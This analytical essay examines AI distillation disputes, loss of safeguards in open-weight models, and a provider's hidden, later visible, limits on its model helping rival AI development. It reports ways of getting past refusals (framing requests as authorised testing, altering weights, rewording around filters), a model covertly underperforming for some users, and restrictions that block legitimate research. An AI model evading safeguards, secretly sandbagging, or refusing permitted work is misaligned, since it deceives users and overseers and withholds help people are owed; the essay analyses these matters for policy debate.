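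Z.ai attributes the improvement to further training of the base model it used for GLM-5.2, in longer and more varied task environments, and does not mention distillation. This is compatible with Anthropic's accusation, because a teacher model can help write such tasks, but Z.ai may also have written them all itself. GLM-5.3 shows that a company accused of distillation can build a dangerous model, but not that Z.ai needed Claude to do so, because neither company has published where the training data came from.

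### Whether the copies lack safeguards

Anthropic argues that models built by unauthorised distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build. This is clearly right about the classifiers that screen requests and the checks on accounts, which are separate from the original model, so the new model can't learn them from the original's answers. But refusals appear among those answers, so a distiller that kept them in its training data would pass some of that behaviour on. The distiller can also add its own refusal training.

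CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that an open-weight model accused of being a copy can have real safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks to get around the refusals. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI presented without a malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models.

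Later models behaved similarly. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in the joint British and American tests, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. A model might reasonably treat work in a test environment as legitimate security research, so these results don't show that the models would help someone who openly said they were planning a crime.

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

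Publishing the weights undid much of this work. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request but engaged 64 percent of the time when the researchers presented the request as authorised security testing. A copy with altered weights engaged every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the alteration reduced refusals from above 90 percent to about 3 and 2 percent, while the model's scientific abilities stayed broadly similar. Other developers published altered versions within days of the release. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this finding, but CAISI also warns that users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals.

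Safeguards are therefore lost mainly because the weights are open. A company that trained an open-weight model entirely on its own data would have the same problem, and a distiller that kept its weights private could run classifiers and check accounts as Anthropic does. Restricting distillation helps here only if it delays open-weight models or makes them less capable. A rival that distils a provider's model and sells access to the resulting model under strict controls poses much less risk of lost safeguards than one that releases the weights, although the usual no-compete clause forbids both.

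Anthropic also fears that foreign laboratories will supply distilled capabilities to armies and intelligence services. Safeguards would hardly matter in that case, because the developer would be deliberately helping the user. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites an analysis of over 9,000 Chinese military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, which found that the military wanted AI for command, intelligence and targeting. The analysis shows that there is demand, but it doesn't show how much distillation helps to meet it.

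Anthropic also reports that Moonshot's service passed some users' requests on to Claude, including one linked to the Chinese military about analysing surveillance video. If Claude answers such requests, the military is using Claude itself. Blocking false accounts could therefore have some security value even if distillation added nothing to a rival's model.

### Whether restrictions reduce what distillers take

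Account bans alone seem to have worked poorly. Anthropic said in February that distillers replaced each banned account with a new one, and that a single network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic announced better detection and stricter verification of the kinds of account that distillers used most. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about copying attempts. These measures did not prevent the alleged Alibaba campaign, which started on April 22 and became the largest yet, though they may have prevented something larger.

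Anthropic reported much better results on October 12, saying that new defences focused on transcripts of Claude's reasoning had cut the reasoning data taken by distillers by about 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic now controls how this data moves between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it. It also bans persistent offenders, limits their usage or bills them for blocked requests. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts and says it turned away significant revenue in the process.

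The figure is Anthropic's own, and a provider can only count what it detects or estimates. Suppose distillers take 100 billion reasoning tokens a month and the provider detects 80 billion of them. If new defences cut the detected part by 95 percent, to 4 billion, but don't affect the other 20 billion, distillers still take 24 billion, a fall of 76 percent overall. The real reduction could be closer to 95 percent, because defences may also hinder campaigns that the provider never identified.

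The figure also covers only reasoning. A distiller that loses the reasoning transcripts can still collect final answers and programs, which help train the student model, though less per exchange. The figure also reflects the first results of new measures, and distillers adapt quickly, as MiniMax did when it moved to a new model within a day.

These defences also burden honest customers. Anthropic says its system wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of legitimate use. If that rate applies to individual requests, the system could wrongly flag up to a million of every billion legitimate ones. That rate is low for a customer who can try again, but false flags are a bigger problem for someone whose work regularly resembles distillation, such as a researcher who studies how models reason.

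Despite these doubts, the October figures are the best evidence that restrictions can work. Lambert thought in February that fully preventing distillation through scattered accounts was almost impossible. That may still be true, but a tenfold reduction in the most valuable data would be a considerable success if outsiders confirmed it.

### Whether distillers can turn to other sources

When one provider blocks most of the data a distiller takes from it, the distiller may lose a much smaller share of its total training data. Suppose a company takes 60 percent of its training data from one provider, and the provider then blocks 95 percent of that data. The company loses 57 percent of its total. If it replaces half of the loss from other sources, it has 71.5 percent of the original amount.

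More generally, the share of data that remains is

R = 1 − s × b × (1 − r),

where s is the share that came from the provider, b is the fraction of it that the provider blocks, and r is the fraction of the loss that the distiller replaces. With s at 60 percent, the results are:

| Blocked by the provider (b) | Loss replaced (r) | Data remaining (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 46% |
| 95% | none | 43% |
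| 99% | none | 40.6% |
| 90% | half | 73% |
| 95% | half | 71.5% |
| 99% | half | 70.3% |

In this example, it hardly matters whether a provider blocks 90 or 99 percent, the full range of Anthropic's estimate. The availability of substitutes matters far more. If several providers that together supplied 90 percent of a distiller's data each blocked 95 percent of their share, and the distiller could replace only a quarter of the loss, it would keep about 36 percent of its data. This is a reason for providers to share information about distillers, though when the largest sellers in a market coordinate, everyone they agree to exclude also has fewer choices.

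Distillers have alternatives. If Graphistry's suspicion about GLM-5.2 is correct, Z.ai has already drawn on two American providers. Lambert noted that many models are now good enough at mathematics to serve as teachers. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also bought records of conversations from services whose users had legitimate accounts. A provider can't recognise this kind of distillation from the requests, because the users weren't distilling when they sent them.

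Developers can also distill from open-weight models, and no provider can cut off that access. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. Every strong open-weight release lets other developers generate as much training data as their computing power allows.

Other evidence suggests that substitutes are worse or more expensive. MiniMax moved quickly to the newest Claude model, which suggests that it offered something older ones did not. Lambert considered Claude Opus 4.6 better at long tasks than any other model at the time, though he expected its advantage to shrink within months. He also described distillation as a way for Chinese laboratories to obtain computing power they lack, because the provider's chips generate the data. A laboratory with few chips can't easily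 replace that computing power by running an open-weight teacher itself.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats all data as equally valuable. A distiller that replaces lost reasoning transcripts with ordinary chat records may have as many tokens as before but a worse student. If it had collected far more data than it needed, losing a third would change little. A 28.5 percent loss of data could therefore reduce the student's ability by much more or much less than 28.5 percent.

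### Whether the delay gives defenders useful time

AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, defenders with access to them can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

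| Open-weight model | Tests | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber capabilities | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall capabilities | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
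| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, cyber capabilities | US frontier as a whole | about 4 months |

These estimates are rough. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Its simulated networks also have no active defenders. Most of the figures concern hacking, and these don't measure how quickly knowledge relevant to biological weapons spreads.

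AISI cautioned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 was released in August, about four months after that jump, and nearly equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in Anthropic's tests. CAISI's comparison also included American models that only vetted customers may use. GLM-5.3 is less than four months behind the models that an ordinary person can use for hacking, and might not be behind at all.

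The lag narrowed over the same period in which providers reported larger and larger distillation campaigns. Defenders of restrictions could argue that distillation caused the narrowing and that stopping it would restore the lost months. But Chinese laboratories may have improved their own training, or the American models may have become easier to catch for a while, as sceptics could reply. AISI measured the lag but did not test its causes, so its figures are consistent with all of these explanations.

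The substitution example gives a rough idea of how much delay restrictions might add. Suppose a distiller needs 45 days to collect its data, the length of the alleged Alibaba campaign, and can't begin training until it has finished. If it collects data at 71.5 percent of its former rate, it needs 63 days, a delay of about two and a half weeks. At 43 percent, it needs 105 days, a delay of two months. Relative to a four-month lag, the longer delay would be substantial and the shorter one modest. The delay would be shorter in either case if the distiller could train on part of the data while collecting the rest.

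Stopping one distillation campaign could also delay several later models. Wildeford argues that distillation helps a laboratory build its next model as well as its current one, because AI systems increasingly help with AI research. The effect would be weaker if Lambert is right that most progress now depends on reinforcement learning that laboratories must do themselves.

Some evidence suggests that defenders use the time. Anthropic says that vetted organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through the Project Glasswing programme. This number overstates the protection achieved so far, because users are protected only once the software's maker fixes a flaw and they install the fix. Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks, which also implies that it thought even a short delay was useful.

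A longer lag also hurts defenders, however. Anthropic vets only a small share of the organisations that need to protect themselves, and Z.ai argues that advanced tools should also be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was also cheaper than Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models solved reliably, at $6.12 per task compared with $15.17. A small company that can't get access to Mythos might use an open-weight model to check its own software, and restricting distillation would delay that company as well as attackers.

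Restrictions on distillation can delay only the spread of capabilities that are not yet public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai has released GLM-5.3 under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify it. Further restrictions on access to Claude therefore cannot delay the spread of capabilities that GLM-5.3 already has. They can still protect the best closed models' lead over GLM-5.3, which was more than 23 percentage points in August on Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures.

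## Whether limiting rivals' AI development is a safety measure

Besides copying a model's answers, rivals can use the model to write software for building their next system. In June 2026, Anthropic limited this kind of help from Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, and gave safety as the reason. It also noted that its usage terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. The restriction is an unusually clear case of a provider enforcing a no-compete clause in the name of safety.

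### From hidden limits to a visible fallback

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, about three weeks before the date Moonshot's Randy Xian gave when he defended Kimi K3. Fable 5's 319-page system card, a safety document that comes with a new model, included a passage on "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced large language models. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Anthropic gave three examples of such work: pretraining pipelines, which prepare huge amounts of text and train a new model on it; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads the training over many chips; and chip design.

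Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and the user would not know. Anthropic said it might do this by modifying the prompt before the model read it, using steering vectors to push the model's internal state in a chosen direction, or fine-tuning a small number of parameters. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic as saying that it expected little change in the model's behaviour apart from its reduced effectiveness at developing frontier models.

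Fable 5's other new safeguards were visible to users. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or distillation, the older model Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers, developers and policy experts began protesting on social media within hours. Anthropic soon told her magazine, Fortune, that it would make the limits visible. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

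Anthropic explained the trade-off between visible and hidden safeguards in a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Someone who gets a notice whenever the filter catches a request can reword the request until the notice disappears. To prevent this, the filter must also catch the rewordings, which means it will catch more innocent requests too. A hidden safeguard gives users no such notice, so Anthropic could make it narrower and release the model sooner.

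Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 on June 11. Under the revised version, a flagged request in the web, desktop or mobile app goes to the latest Opus model, and the app tells the user which model answered. On the main API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback.

| | Announced June 9 | Revised June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answers a flagged request | Fable 5, made less effective | Opus 4.8, or none on the API by default |
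| What the user learns | nothing | that a fallback occurred, or why the API refused |
| Estimated reach | about 0.03% of traffic, under 0.1% of organisations | no estimate |
| Wrongly flagged requests | very few expected | possibly more while Anthropic refines the classifiers |

The revised passage says only that the limits should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. The old estimate probably doesn't apply to the new classifiers, since Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives.

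The limits were still in force when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes testing the model with all its classifiers on. When a classifier blocked a request related to AI research and development, Opus 5 took over.

### Whether Claude speeds up less careful developers

Anthropic argues that recent models can speed up the development of new ones, and that other developers who get this help may build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models, but without enforcement they restrain only developers who choose to comply. A classifier also restrains those most willing to break the terms.

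The claim that Claude speeds up AI development is well supported for engineering and weaker for research as a whole. Anthropic found in June, by its own internal measures, that AI was meaningfully accelerating its work, but by well short of a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. Most of the gain came from engineering tasks, and less from deciding what research to do. Pretraining pipelines and training infrastructure are mostly engineering, so the limits at least cover the kind of work where Claude helps most. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully open about these measures "for competitive reasons", so outsiders can't check the size of the gain, which is part of the evidence for the safety claim.

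Anthropic also concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for dangerous automation of AI research. This does not necessarily undermine its case for the limits, because a model can help a rival considerably without replacing its researchers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier model, Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. If METR is right, Anthropic may have underestimated the danger, which would strengthen the case for caution, including in Anthropic's own use of its models.

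The harm from acceleration is harder to estimate. In June, Anthropic referred readers to the section on acceleration in its February *Risk Report* (2026). The *Risk Report* describes the factors it lists there as inherently difficult to quantify or analyse, but still meaningful caveats to the company's low estimates of risk. It also says that if highly advanced AI arrives before computing hardware is at its most plentiful, later progress may be less abrupt and the resulting imbalances of power smaller, which seems to favour earlier development. Anthropic repeated in the June card that it was uncertain how severe the risks of acceleration were. It made a reasonable case for precaution, but it did not show that slowing rivals would prevent a particular harm.

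Some developers do have weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3, for instance, lost most of its refusals once others altered its published weights. But the classifiers respond only to the topic of a request, so a rival would lose Fable's help with a pretraining pipeline however good its safeguards were. A restriction that fitted Anthropic's argument more closely would exempt developers that had shown their safeguards were commensurate.

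Anthropic could fairly answer that it has no good way to examine a rival, because few laboratories would agree to show a competitor their security arrangements and unreleased models. An independent evaluator could avoid this problem, with some added expense and delay. Anthropic already vets customers in other dangerous fields. The September card describes one programme that relaxes the biology safeguards for approved users and a planned one for cybersecurity, but the introduction that lists them includes no similar programme for AI development.

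The no-compete clause matters less to the argument than it seems to, because a contractual ban doesn't make an activity dangerous, and the clause covers different activities from the classifiers. The classifiers could flag requests from a university group that trains a model from scratch to study it, even though a group with no plan to offer the model to anyone probably isn't building a competing product. A startup that uses Claude to build a rival bookkeeping program may well breach the clause, but the classifiers wouldn't stop it. Anthropic therefore chose to enforce only the part of its clause that concerns frontier models. This fits a safety motive better than a wish to hinder every competitor, but it also fits a commercial motive, because other frontier laboratories are Anthropic's most important competitors.

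Enforcing the terms against the developers most willing to break them is sensible. If honest labs avoid using Claude for this work and dishonest labs don't, an unenforced clause gives the dishonest labs an advantage. But those labs are also the most likely to disguise their requests, for example by splitting a training system into pieces that look like ordinary programming. Anthropic originally hid the limits partly to make such disguises harder. Now that the limits are visible, they probably stop honest researchers and careless rivals more reliably than determined rivals.

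### How much the limits slow a rival

A flagged customer loses only the difference between Fable and the model that replaces it. Anthropic's tests give some idea of that difference in June. On a task that involved speeding up the training of a small language model, Mythos 5 achieved an average speed-up of 69.6 times, compared with 32.6 for Opus 4.8 and 50.7 for the older Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements and judged the result good enough, so a user who told it to continue might have recovered some of the loss.

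Speeding up one small program by a factor of 70 doesn't make a whole project 70 times faster. Suppose a rival would need T months to build its next model without AI help, and a share e of that time goes to work that the limits cover. If Fable makes this work k₁ times faster and the fallback model makes it k₂ times faster, the limits delay the rival by

D = T × e × (1/k₂ − 1/k₁).

If the limits cover half the work in a 12-month project, and Fable speeds up that work by a factor of 2 and the fallback by a factor of 1.6, the delay D is 0.75 months, or about three weeks. If the limits cover only a fifth of the work, D is about nine days. These inputs are invented, but they show that even a substantial gap between two models may cause only a short delay.

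The gap has also changed since June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published on July 24, rated that model's abilities in AI research and development as comparable to those of Mythos 5. By September, the fallback for a flagged request was therefore about as good at this work as the model whose help Anthropic had limited in June. Fable 5.1 is better still on most tests, so the limits still withhold some help. If Fable 5.1 gave a speed-up of 2.2 and Opus 5 gave 2, the 12-month project in the example would lose about eight days.

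A blocked laboratory could also use another company's model, which would be good enough for some of the work. In Anthropic's June comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and Fable 5 scored 84.3. The gap was much larger on SWE-bench Pro, which consists of real software problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 58.6 percent and Fable 5 scored 80.

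These small delays cast doubt on both explanations of the limits. If the limits barely slow a rival, they add little to either safety or Anthropic's market position. Anthropic may have expected the limits to matter more for later models, which could speed up research much more than Fable 5 did. A provider that waited for such a model before building its classifiers would have less time to correct the classifiers' mistakes.

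The June card also gives a safety reason for the limits that doesn't depend on rivals being careless. Anthropic considers whether Claude itself might act on harmful goals and undermine research at another developer that relies on it. Anthropic counts the limits as one factor that reduces this risk, because they make Fable less attractive for important work at rival laboratories. It can also monitor its own staff's use of Claude much better than a customer's. The argument is coherent, but it would hardly justify the limits on its own, because the company rated its overall alignment risk very low and found that Mythos 5 was unlikely to have consistent goals of this kind.

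### Anthropic's exemption for itself

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was hindering others while using its own best model for frontier research. Goldman quotes him as concluding that the frontier therefore advances and the "power imbalance increases".

Howard's objection is very strong against any claim that the limits slow AI development overall. Suppose Anthropic needs ten months to build its next model with Claude's help, and its closest rival needs twelve with that help and thirteen without it. The limits increase Anthropic's lead from two months to three, but the world's most advanced model still arrives after ten. The limits could delay that model only if Anthropic felt less pressure and chose to take longer. Anthropic does not promise to do so in the passages announcing and revising the limits.

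In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert estimated from the earlier Mythos launch that Anthropic had waited more than two months after training Mythos 5 to release it, though he acknowledged that this was an imperfect measure. The delay gave the company time to build safeguards, but its staff also used the model extensively in their own work, including research, before the public had access.

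The best reply is that if the danger comes from powerful systems without adequate safeguards, rather than from the pace of development, a developer with good safeguards can consistently use a tool that it withholds from others. A licensed laboratory that handles a dangerous virus doesn't contradict itself by refusing to send samples to anyone who asks. In its February report, Anthropic added that it needs to remain a competitive frontier company to develop safety practices that others can afford to copy, and to warn governments credibly about what its models can do. It also wrote that it didn't think its position should be preserved no matter what.

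But a licensed laboratory gets its licence from someone else, whereas Anthropic decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough and that the same limits should apply to every other developer. Its confidence has since fallen, and in September it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic may still be more careful than most of its rivals, and its model behaved better than other developers' models in its June tests. But it ran those tests itself, and a model's good behaviour is only one part of a developer's safeguards.

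Anthropic's exemption for itself therefore makes sense as a safety measure only to those who believe that its own lead makes the world safer.

### The cost to independent research

Lambert complained that the limits hurt people who study and build models outside the large companies. He regards their work as crucial to keeping AI safe because it spreads understanding of AI beyond a few laboratories. He wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field of model building.

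Some safety research requires the kind of work that the filter covers. For example, to test whether removing information about weapons from the training text makes a model less dangerous, a team has to train at least two models from scratch, one with the information and one without. It needs a pretraining pipeline and, unless the models are small, distributed infrastructure. The team may intend to publish its methods, which would help both safety researchers and rival developers.

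Anthropic replied that the limits were narrow, estimating that they affected 0.03 percent of traffic. That figure is an average over all customers, most of whom never build a language model. If the affected organisations sent 0.1 percent of the traffic, about 30 percent of their requests would run into the limits. If they sent 1 percent, the figure would be 3 percent. Anthropic hasn't published that share, so its estimate can't show that the burden on them was light.

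In posts that Goldman quotes, Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared that Fable could refuse or underperform when researchers used AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. He said that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress and is bad for humanity on balance. He seems to exaggerate what the filter is intended to cover, since medicine is not among Anthropic's examples, but it is more plausible that the filter would affect medical research by mistake. A hospital group that trains a large model on protein data may need much the same software as a company building a chatbot, and a classifier given only the code could easily confuse the two.

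Researchers can still use the fallback model, which limits their loss but doesn't help Anthropic's case much, because the harm to researchers and the benefit to safety both grow with the gap between the two models. If the fallback is nearly as good as Fable, the limits barely hurt researchers and barely slow rivals. Vetted access would avoid this trade-off by letting approved researchers use Fable while the limits still applied to everyone else. A university group would also be easier to vet than a rival laboratory, since it would usually have fewer commercial secrets to protect.

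### Foreign adversaries as the intended target

Some of these objections would be weaker if the limits were aimed mainly at foreign adversaries. Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, and its phrase "most willing to violate these terms" would describe such companies well. At the end of the section on acceleration in its February report, Anthropic says it particularly hopes for progress against distillation and refers readers to its post accusing three of these companies.

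Anthropic didn't make this argument in the passages on the limits, however. It wrote about "other AI developers" without naming a country, and the classifiers apply to American customers as well. It already refuses service to customers in countries outside its list, and it treats distillation as a separate category with its own filter. The limits on AI development could still provide some extra protection against a foreign laboratory that evades those barriers. But if foreign laboratories had been the only concern, Anthropic could have exempted American and allied organisations after checking their identity. The breadth of the limits suggests it was worried about other frontier developers generally, or wanted to hold them back, or both.

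### Secrecy as a separate fault

A provider can defend restricting a use without defending a decision to hide the restriction. Lambert thought Anthropic was within its rights to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, even though they could be frustrating, and asked why it hadn't used a classifier for AI research too. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considered the restriction on AI research legitimate, even if competition was part of the reason for it, but called the secrecy a serious mistake.

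The secrecy added harms that an open refusal doesn't cause. A customer who gets a refusal can use another tool, but one who unknowingly gets weakened advice may build on it, spend money on a training run that goes badly, and look for the error in their own work. They also pay Fable's price, which Lambert gives as $50 per million output tokens, for an answer that Anthropic has made worse on purpose. A researcher comparing models might publish results that understate Fable's ability. Someone the filter flagged by mistake would have no reason to complain, so Anthropic would learn about fewer of the filter's mistakes.

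Secrecy also affects customers whose requests never trigger the filter. Once they know that a provider sometimes makes its model underperform, they cannot tell whether a poor answer about AI development is deliberate. Lambert also worried that this sets a precedent for having a model secretly manipulate a workplace whose use of AI the provider considers unsafe, although he stressed that Anthropic had not done this.

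The hidden limits were also in tension with Anthropic's other safety concern. The June card treats a model that undermines another developer's research as a danger, yet under the hidden limits Claude would have done poorer work for another developer without telling it. This is much less alarming than a model acting on its own goals, because Anthropic chose the behaviour and confined it to certain tasks, but the two might look the same to the developer.

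In Anthropic's defence, it had publicly disclosed the limits and hid only their use in particular conversations. A company that wanted to sabotage rivals and escape blame would be unlikely to have described its methods in a document published on the day of release. Anthropic also had a real security reason for hiding when the limits were applied, but that reason applied equally to biology and cybersecurity, where it had accepted the disadvantages of visible filters. Anthropic said it treated these areas differently because it wanted to launch quickly. Lambert argued that a company for which safety was non-negotiable would not have released the model with an unclear filter in one of its areas of concern.

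The episode damaged Anthropic's credibility. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy and now a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. His point is about what people will believe, so it could be right even if Anthropic acted entirely for safety. If officials come to treat safety warnings as sales tactics, they may ignore a warning that is sincere and correct. Anthropic would have to weigh that risk to safety against delaying its rivals by perhaps a few weeks.

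In the model welfare section of the revised card, Anthropic calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards", which gave its critics some evidence of a commercial motive. The evidence is weak, since the phrase may simply refer to customers who use Claude to compete.

Anthropic ended the deception by making the limits visible, but it kept the restriction. Lambert praised Anthropic for acting quickly and said the change addressed a key concern, though it didn't fully restore trust. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Howard's objection applies equally to an open restriction, because Anthropic still uses its best model for research that it limits for everyone else.

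## The argument that safety is a cover for protecting market position

Dean Ball's warning about Fable 5 echoed a charge that critics make against AI providers in general: they cite danger in order to protect their market position. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Providers gain when rivals lose access to their models.
2. Broad usage terms leave providers free to choose whom to punish.
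3. Safety is the reason that outsiders find hardest to challenge.
4. Providers' conduct fits their commercial interests better than it fits the danger.

The first three premises concern incentive and opportunity. They justify suspicion, but a company can have an incentive and an opportunity without acting on them. Only the fourth premise offers evidence of what motivated a decision.

The second premise is easy to accept because Anthropic's no-compete clause, read literally, would put many of its business customers in breach. Anthropic hardly wants to ban them all, so it has to choose when to enforce the clause. It could punish the customers it sees as commercial threats and overlook the rest, but it could also use its discretion to spare harmless companies.

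### Providers that compete with their customers

Brookings traces the incentive to the economics of the models. Models are becoming similar in ability and competitors copy improvements quickly, so a provider that sells only access to a model may soon earn little more than its costs. Yet Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products must bring in $650 billion a year to give investors a 10 percent return on planned infrastructure. Providers are therefore moving into applications, where they hope to earn more but where their own customers already sell products.

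Cursor, one such customer, built its programming software largely on Anthropic's models. In February 2025, Anthropic launched a programming tool of its own, Claude Code. By early 2026, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market and together held over 70 percent of it. When Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work in February 2026, shares fell in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell specialised services in those fields.

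A supplier in this position can cut its customer off, or keep the best service for its own application. Whether cutting the customer off is profitable depends on where the customer's users go. Suppose a supplier makes $4 million a year in profit selling access to a programming startup, and would make $16 million if all the startup's users moved to the supplier's own tool. Cutting the startup off is profitable only if more than a quarter of them move. If the startup can switch to another company's model within days, it will probably keep most of its users, and the supplier will just lose a customer. Slowing the service might be profitable even then, because the startup would keep paying while some of its users drifted away.

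Brookings accepts that refusing a customer may not work while the customer can get comparable models elsewhere. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost 90 percent of the $37 billion enterprise market at the end of 2025, and all three have no-compete clauses. If all three refused a developer, it could still use cheap Chinese open-weight models, which Brookings regards as a way around an American blockade.

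The American providers therefore have a commercial reason, besides any safety reason, to want those models restricted. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of having this motive in July 2026. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" and that labelling Chinese open models as stolen would discourage American developers from building on them.

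Anthropic has restricted access to its models for competitive reasons. In 2025, it cut off Windsurf, a programming startup that OpenAI was about to buy, and its chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". It later blocked OpenAI and xAI. But these cases are poor evidence that safety is a cover, because Brookings reports no appeal to safety in any of them.

### Safety rules as a barrier to entry

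A provider that can end a contract on thirty days' notice doesn't need an excuse to drop a customer, even though outsiders find safety claims hard to check. Safety would be a more useful cover in politics, where a company may want rules that bind its competitors.

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's leading companies gain control over rules meant to restrain them. Safety rules can benefit those companies because they can more easily afford to comply. A rule that costs $20 million a year to follow would take 0.1 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue, which Brookings puts at roughly $20 billion, but half the revenue of a startup with $40 million in sales. Such a rule would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, even though it applies equally to every company. Exempting small developers would remove much of this effect.

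Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* finds a precedent in American meat inspection, citing a 2024 study by the economist Patrick Newman. Congress passed an inspection law in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public. The large Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because it got American meat back into European markets. Their main dispute was over who would pay for it, and they succeeded in keeping the cost on the Treasury. According to Newman, the system let the large packers block legislation they disliked and extended federal requirements to their smaller competitors.

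Malone News argues that something very similar is happening in AI. The history of meat inspection supports a more limited conclusion, that the law could have served the packers and also protected people who ate the meat. European governments had restricted American meat on sanitary grounds, so the packers profited from inspection partly because it reassured buyers about a problem those governments took seriously. To show that capture harmed the public, a critic would have to show that the rules kept small packers out without making meat safer.

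In September 2026, Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier" and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), which quotes his reply, Sacks said the two companies had a duopoly on the most advanced models and could slow down without anyone's permission. He said they wanted to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel, and wanted evaluators to police competitors that were not even at the frontier. If they refused to slow down on their own, he wrote, people would know they were seeking regulatory capture.

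Sacks's test is reasonable up to a point, since a company that thinks its unreleased model is too dangerous can hold it back whatever the government does. But a company might sincerely believe that pausing alone would only let a less careful competitor take the lead. Antitrust authorities might well object if the two largest sellers privately agreed to hold back their products, so a company that asks for legal clarity may be sincere. Sacks also argued that lawsuits and customers already punish companies for unsafe models. If so, providers have a commercial reason to do real safety work rather than pretend to.

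*How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, an article in The American Conservative, makes a similar charge, citing Anthropic's decision not to sign a July 2026 open letter in favour of open-weight models. Amodei has said that Anthropic doesn't want to ban such models, but the article points out that the mandatory safety testing and crackdown on large-scale distillation he favours could still restrict them considerably. It concludes that Anthropic's real aim is to control the technology.

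OpenAI and Google signed the letter, though they too sell access to closed models and would gain if open competitors disappeared, so a commercial interest in closed models doesn't by itself explain Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic may worry more about open weights than they do, or it may have less to lose from strict rules, since OpenAI and Google have published some open-weight models.

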